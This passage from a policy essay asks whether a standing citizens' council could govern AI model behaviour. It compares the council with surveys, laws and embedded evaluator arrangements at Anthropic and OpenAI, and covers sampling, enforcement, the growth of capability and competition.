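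The developer replies to each of the four in July. It publishes the new clause on 1 September, and the council has 30 days to object. The council asks the developer to rewrite one ambiguous sentence, and the developer agrees. A model trained on the new clause comes out in December.

In February 2028, 45 of the panel's members return to meet with the council for a day. An outside laboratory has run 200 test prompts for each recommendation on the old and new models. To check the automatic grading, panel members with different politics have graded a sample of the answers by hand, without knowing which model wrote them.

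| Recommendation | Developer's reply | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Give the strongest case for each main position | Accepted, with new text and training | Answers that did so rose from 62% to 88% |
| State well-established facts plainly, even if one party disputes them | Already in the text; promised more training | 80% before, 81% after |
| Give an opinion if the user asks twice | Rejected, because one model's opinion could sway millions of voters | Both models nearly always declined |
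| Refuse to write political messages tailored to one person | Accepted only for messages that use private data | New model refused 95% of requests under the developer's wording, but 60% under the panel's |

The developer has implemented the first recommendation. The one-point change on the second is well within the margin of error, about 5.5 points either way for each score. The developer may have kept its promise to train the model more, but the behavior hasn't measurably changed, so the register lists the recommendation as unfinished.

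The last row would cause the most argument, because the developer can truthfully report 95% even though the model still writes many of the messages the panel wanted stopped. Recording both figures prevents the developer from reporting a modified recommendation as a complete success.

By this time, two rotations have replaced 16 of the 24 council members who chose the clause. The other eight can tell the newcomers why the council worded the question as it did. The council asks the developer to report again in six months on the second recommendation and moves on to a new clause.

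### Would a survey, a single consultation or a law do better?

Surveys can cover more ground than a council in less time. The hypothetical council took 13 months over one clause, whereas OpenAI's 1,000 participants assessed at least 5,000 prompts between them and Anthropic interviewed 81,000 users in a week. Surveys are also more precise. On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, a random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, compared with 13 for a panel of 60. A developer that wants to know whether people prefer shorter answers should therefore run a survey.

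Surveys work less well when a good answer depends on a trade-off. OpenAI, which designed its own survey, says that participants judged each behavior in isolation, for example judging erotica without considering child safety, and that better methods would give people more context and more time to deliberate. Frazier (2026), writing about regulation more broadly in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, says that polling provides only broad indicators of what the public thinks.

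But this is an argument for deliberation, which a single assembly could provide. The case for permanence is the same as for governments. A standing body gives the organiser less control over when to consult the public, and its members are still there to check the result. Anthropic's record supports this case, since the company wrote its 2026 constitution without repeating the 2023 experiment.

*Lost in Translation* (2025) compares how the United States, Colombia and Australia consulted their citizens on AI, and its subtitle describes policymakers as "not really listening". A standing council could keep asking policymakers for a response, but it would need some way to impose consequences for ignoring it.

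Other critics worry that a council would leave too little room for conflict. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that companies favor orderly, consensus-seeking processes, but that the public interest also needs room for people to challenge those in power. A company with a council could dismiss protesters by saying it had already consulted the public. Letting outsiders propose clauses and publishing minority views would help, but the company's opponents still wouldn't be participants.

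A great advantage of ordinary legislation is that it binds every developer, and a company can't abolish it after a change of management. Frazier recalls that Facebook once let users vote on some of its policies, but the experiment failed because of low turnout. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri thinks voluntary efforts don't address the central problem. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), he argues that no democratic body has the authority to set the principles for AI behavior, and that public institutions should have it. He allows for several forms, including public participation in writing the principles and public bodies that interpret them in concrete cases.

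Abiri is probably right about questions such as whether AI may choose military targets, where a company's promise is a poor substitute for a law. But legislators are an awkward choice to write the clause on contested politics, because the governing party has an interest in how a model describes it and its opponents. Frazier's plan reduces this problem by giving the choice to citizens, but a government agency would still help prepare their briefing, and a government that disliked their choice could change the rules for its contracts. For that clause, a legislature would do better to require a council and a public reply, and leave the wording to others.

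## Where does the comparison with AI models break down?

A citizens' council advises a government elected by the people of one place. An AI developer sells access to a model in many countries, and almost none of its users have a say in who runs the company. Some of the problems this causes are serious, but a council could be designed to avoid others, and a few also exist in cities.

### Who would the lottery draw from?

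Ostbelgien can invite residents at random because its municipalities keep lists of everyone who lives there. Nobody keeps a list of the people a model affects. The developer's list of accounts is a poor substitute because it leaves out people who use the model through another company's app and people who never use it, such as a job applicant whose CV an employer runs through it. A lottery among account holders would select too many people who already like the model, much as Madrid's Observatory had too many members who already knew the city's website.

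City lotteries miss affected people as well. Wallonia's first mixed committee excluded foreigners, and most of the pupils covered by Ostbelgien's phone ban were too young to serve on a panel. In both cases the organisers knew whom they had left out and could have included them by changing a rule, whereas the organisers of an AI lottery often wouldn't know whom they had missed.

A worldwide lottery would also have problems. If a panel of 100 matched the world's population by country, India would get about 18 seats, China 17 and the United States four. Belgium would get a seat in roughly one draw out of seven. Some seats would also go to countries where the model isn't on sale. Allocating seats by use would fix that, but it would favor rich countries and again leave out non-users.

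National panels are more practical. A developer could put the same question to panels in several countries, each drawn from a population register or, as in Toronto, from household addresses. The developer could change the common behavior document where the panels agreed, and have the model follow each country's panel in that country where they disagreed. This would work well for a question like how to present election information, but it could be dangerous for one like how to talk about a religious minority that most of a country dislikes. The developer would need minimum standards that no national panel could lower, and it is hard to say who would have the right to set them. Good design can make up for the missing register, but no panel could claim to speak for everyone the model affects.

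### What is a reply worth without voters?

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had removed parts of the study as confidential. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked the company for the full text on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused a week later, saying that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

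White's letter was a good reply by the standards of most response duties. White answered promptly, gave a reason and admitted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to check, but the decision did not change. Byrne represents an elected parliament and still had to ask twice, so a council of 24 residents with no legal powers could expect less.

Elections probably put little pressure on Ostbelgien's parliament to meet this duty. Only half of the region's residents had heard of the citizens' dialogue in 2020, and few people are likely to change their vote over a rejected recommendation on nurse training. The bigger problem for the comparison is that an AI company lacks the parliament's right to refuse. The parliament turns down a recommendation on behalf of the voters who elected it, while a company can justify a refusal only by saying that it owns the model.

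A contract could replace part of what elections provide. The developer could promise the council's secretariat a reply within 60 days and pay the council's budget several years in advance. If the developer missed the deadline, the secretariat could sue, although a court can't make a company reply thoughtfully. AI companies already sign agreements with outside evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how that nonprofit can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than having nowhere to complain, but every step is within OpenAI or its foundation. Contracts also expire, and the developer can decline to renew them.

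A clause in the company's charter, its founding legal document, would be much harder to drop than an ordinary company policy, because the board and the shareholders usually both have to approve a change. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic can change its safety policy at any time, so the policy rests mainly on trust. Enforcing a charter clause would still be a problem, because shareholders are usually the ones who can sue over a breach, and they may be glad that the company is spending less time on citizens' recommendations.

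A statute could bind every developer that sells in a country, set a fine for failing to reply, and give the council a right to documents. It would also give voters some influence, since they could remove the legislators who passed a weak law. Oregon's experience suggests that the statute should include a budget. A contract is enough for a trial and could start within months, but a permanent duty to reply belongs in a statute.

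### Can a council keep up?

The usual measure of how fast AI models improve at long tasks is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled professionals on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. It then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance on a task that takes a person two hours. It often finishes much faster than the person, and the figure doesn't mean that it can work alone for two hours.

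*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon, the length of task AI models can manage, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double five times during the official 18-month term of a member of Ostbelgien's council. If the best models could manage one-hour tasks when she joined, they would manage 32-hour tasks when she left. Some early members probably stayed about three years, long enough for ten doublings, or a roughly thousandfold increase.

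The doubling time seems reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A doubling time 10% longer or shorter would still give a 23-fold to 47-fold increase per term.

The practical meaning of a 32-fold increase is less clear. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI performance on real work lags far behind performance on benchmarks. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI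 measured on its own research work, and that OpenAI's measured horizon is growing more slowly. He is probably right that office work is messier than METR's tasks. But even if the true doubling time were twice as long, the horizon would grow more than fivefold in one term.

Some behavior questions change at that speed, especially those about models that act on a user's behalf. Suppose a council adopts a rule that a model must ask before doing anything the user can't undo. On a one-hour task, that might mean two questions. If the number grows in proportion to the length of the task, a 32-hour task would mean 64, and many users would start approving them without reading. The reason for the rule would still hold, but the rule would no longer work, and someone would have to rewrite it, perhaps so that the model works on a copy of the files and asks once at the end.

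Value conflicts change much more slowly. People disagreed about whether to tell a grieving friend an unwelcome truth long before language models existed, and a model's longer time horizon doesn't settle the question. The same goes for whether a model should give its opinion on abortion, or how it should weigh one person's privacy against another's safety. New abilities can raise the stakes, since an opinion from a very persuasive model could do more harm. But the considerations on each side stay mostly the same, so a panel's careful answer could still be useful several years later.

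A council could therefore put the two kinds of question on different timetables. Its panels would spend months on value conflicts, and it would review the practical rules whenever models improved by a set amount. If it chose a fourfold increase in the time horizon, a review would be due about every seven months at the current rate. Recruitment would have to be faster than usual. Vorarlberg's 2025 panel met for only two days, but more than four months passed between the parliament's decision and the meeting. If the council kept a reserve list of members already chosen by lottery, they could meet within weeks.

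The council shouldn't rely on the time horizon alone to trigger a review. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks, so the trigger could have failed just when the models were improving fast. METR has since added longer tasks, but the problem could recur. Another sensible trigger would be the launch of a product that can spend money or send messages for its user.

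The council should be careful about letting AI models do the deliberating so that it can keep pace. In METR's own tests, models fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff didn't find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models could still summarise evidence for members or sort public suggestions, which would save a good deal of time.

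### What could the members see?

A panel on AI behavior would depend more on the developer for information than a citizens' council does on its government. City plans and budgets are usually public, or become public before a vote, and Toronto's planning panel read the same draft guidelines that the planners were working on. Ostbelgien's first two panels got no briefing on existing policy, but they could have found much of it elsewhere. A panel studying a developer's training methods couldn't do that, because the training data and most of the internal tests aren't public.

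The access a developer gives professional evaluators is the best guide to what it might show a council. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had "employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators examine unpublished material and report their conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire.

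The terms differ a good deal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) summarises the Anthropic arrangement, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of OpenAI's.

| Evaluator | People and time | Access | What the company can keep out of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools, much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Information in agreed sensitive categories; Anthropic decides what falls into them |
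| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, test results and researchers | Confidential evidence; anything learned only from employees, unless OpenAI confirms it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including their written reasoning, and selected internal tests | Non-public information; all results on models that OpenAI has not released |

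Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted some limits on their power to redact. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable, according to terms from Apollo quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI granted and declined, and OpenAI's board committee will get Transluce's unredacted findings.

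METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they still have to take METR's word for the conclusions.

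A council chosen by lottery would have more trouble working under these terms than a team of professionals does. OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce sends, and screens them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If it screened council members the same way, it could reject people the lottery had chosen. Even screening done in good faith would skew the membership, for instance by excluding anyone with a relative at a rival company. With rotation, each new group of members would also add to the number of people who know the company's secrets.

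It would be better for members to see few secrets themselves and have an examiner review confidential material for them. The examiner would answer the council's questions and state publicly how redactions had affected each answer. Members would then depend on one expert, much as Ostbelgien's council depends on its secretariat. The council could limit this dependence by choosing the examiner itself and appointing a new one every few years.

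For most of its work, a council on behavior would need less confidential information than METR did. METR was studying the speed of a company's internal research, which outsiders can't measure. Anyone can ask a released model 200 questions about politics and grade the answers. The council would need the examiner mainly for unreleased models and to find out why a model's behavior had changed. Transluce's terms would seriously hinder the review of a rule before release, because they forbid publishing any results on internal models.

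### Can users simply leave?

One argument against a standing council on AI behavior is that it is unnecessary because competition already gives people a say. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can try another the same afternoon, while a Paris resident who dislikes the city's rules has to move away to escape them.

The argument works best for individuals who pay for their own subscription and can judge the answers. An employee usually has to use whatever model the employer bought, and a company that has built its software around one model may need months to change. People who receive a misleading message written by a model can't switch, because they aren't the customer. Users also choose a model for many reasons, so staying with one because it writes good code doesn't imply approval of how it discusses immigration.

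A developer that follows its council's advice may lose customers to a developer without a council. Suppose 100 campaign firms use a model to write political messages tailored to individual voters, and the council persuades the developer to stop the model from writing them. If 90 of the firms move to a rival that still allows it and the other ten give up, the developer has lost all 100 customers but prevented only a tenth of the messages. A rule requiring the model to state well-established facts plainly is less vulnerable to competition, because it benefits everyone who keeps using the model, whatever the rival does. Competition therefore most weakens rules meant to stop determined users from harming other people.

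It also makes companies more secretive. Anthropic withheld METR's evidence from Byrne's committee because rivals might benefit, and Byrne replied that this reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. The worry about rivals doesn't explain why the committee couldn't read the report in confidence, though it may well be sincere.

If several developers shared a council, each would risk losing fewer customers by following its advice, because customers would gain less by switching. Voluntary agreements can partly achieve this. Anthropic signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its own programme as fulfilling its commitments under the same accord. Yet the two companies' evaluators got quite different access, so companies that make the same pledge may still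 carry it out differently. A law could set the same minimum for everyone selling in a country, but it would have little effect on models that people can download and run themselves, since a determined user could keep an old copy.

### The sponsor can still walk away

Despite these differences, a standing body on AI behavior would share one weakness of citizens' councils, which is that they depend on a sponsor who wants them. Madrid's Observatory lost its sponsor at an election, and a company that sponsors such a body can change its mind at any time.

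OpenAI was able to give outside evaluators less access than its chief executive had promised without a vote or a public debate, both of which Madrid's new majority needed to repeal the Observatory. In September 2026 the chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced two months later is much narrower, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, and Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such programmes exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, which it may do.

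Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't send its examiners home, whereas Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. This seems right about the legal position. The harsher claim that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight goes too far, since METR published a finding that alarmed many people and disclosed how much evidence Anthropic had removed.

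Gyges also objects that METR's staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that METR works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. METR discloses this. Aerts and Grandjean made a similar complaint about the academics who evaluate Belgium's citizens' panels. In a small field, people qualified to judge a scheme tend to know those who run it. A council on AI behavior would have the same difficulty finding independent experts, and its randomly chosen members might be the only participants without such ties.

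Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If a government paid the evaluators and guaranteed their access by law, Anthropic could no longer end the arrangement alone. A citizens' council would need the same protection, and would then depend on the government's continued support rather than Anthropic's.
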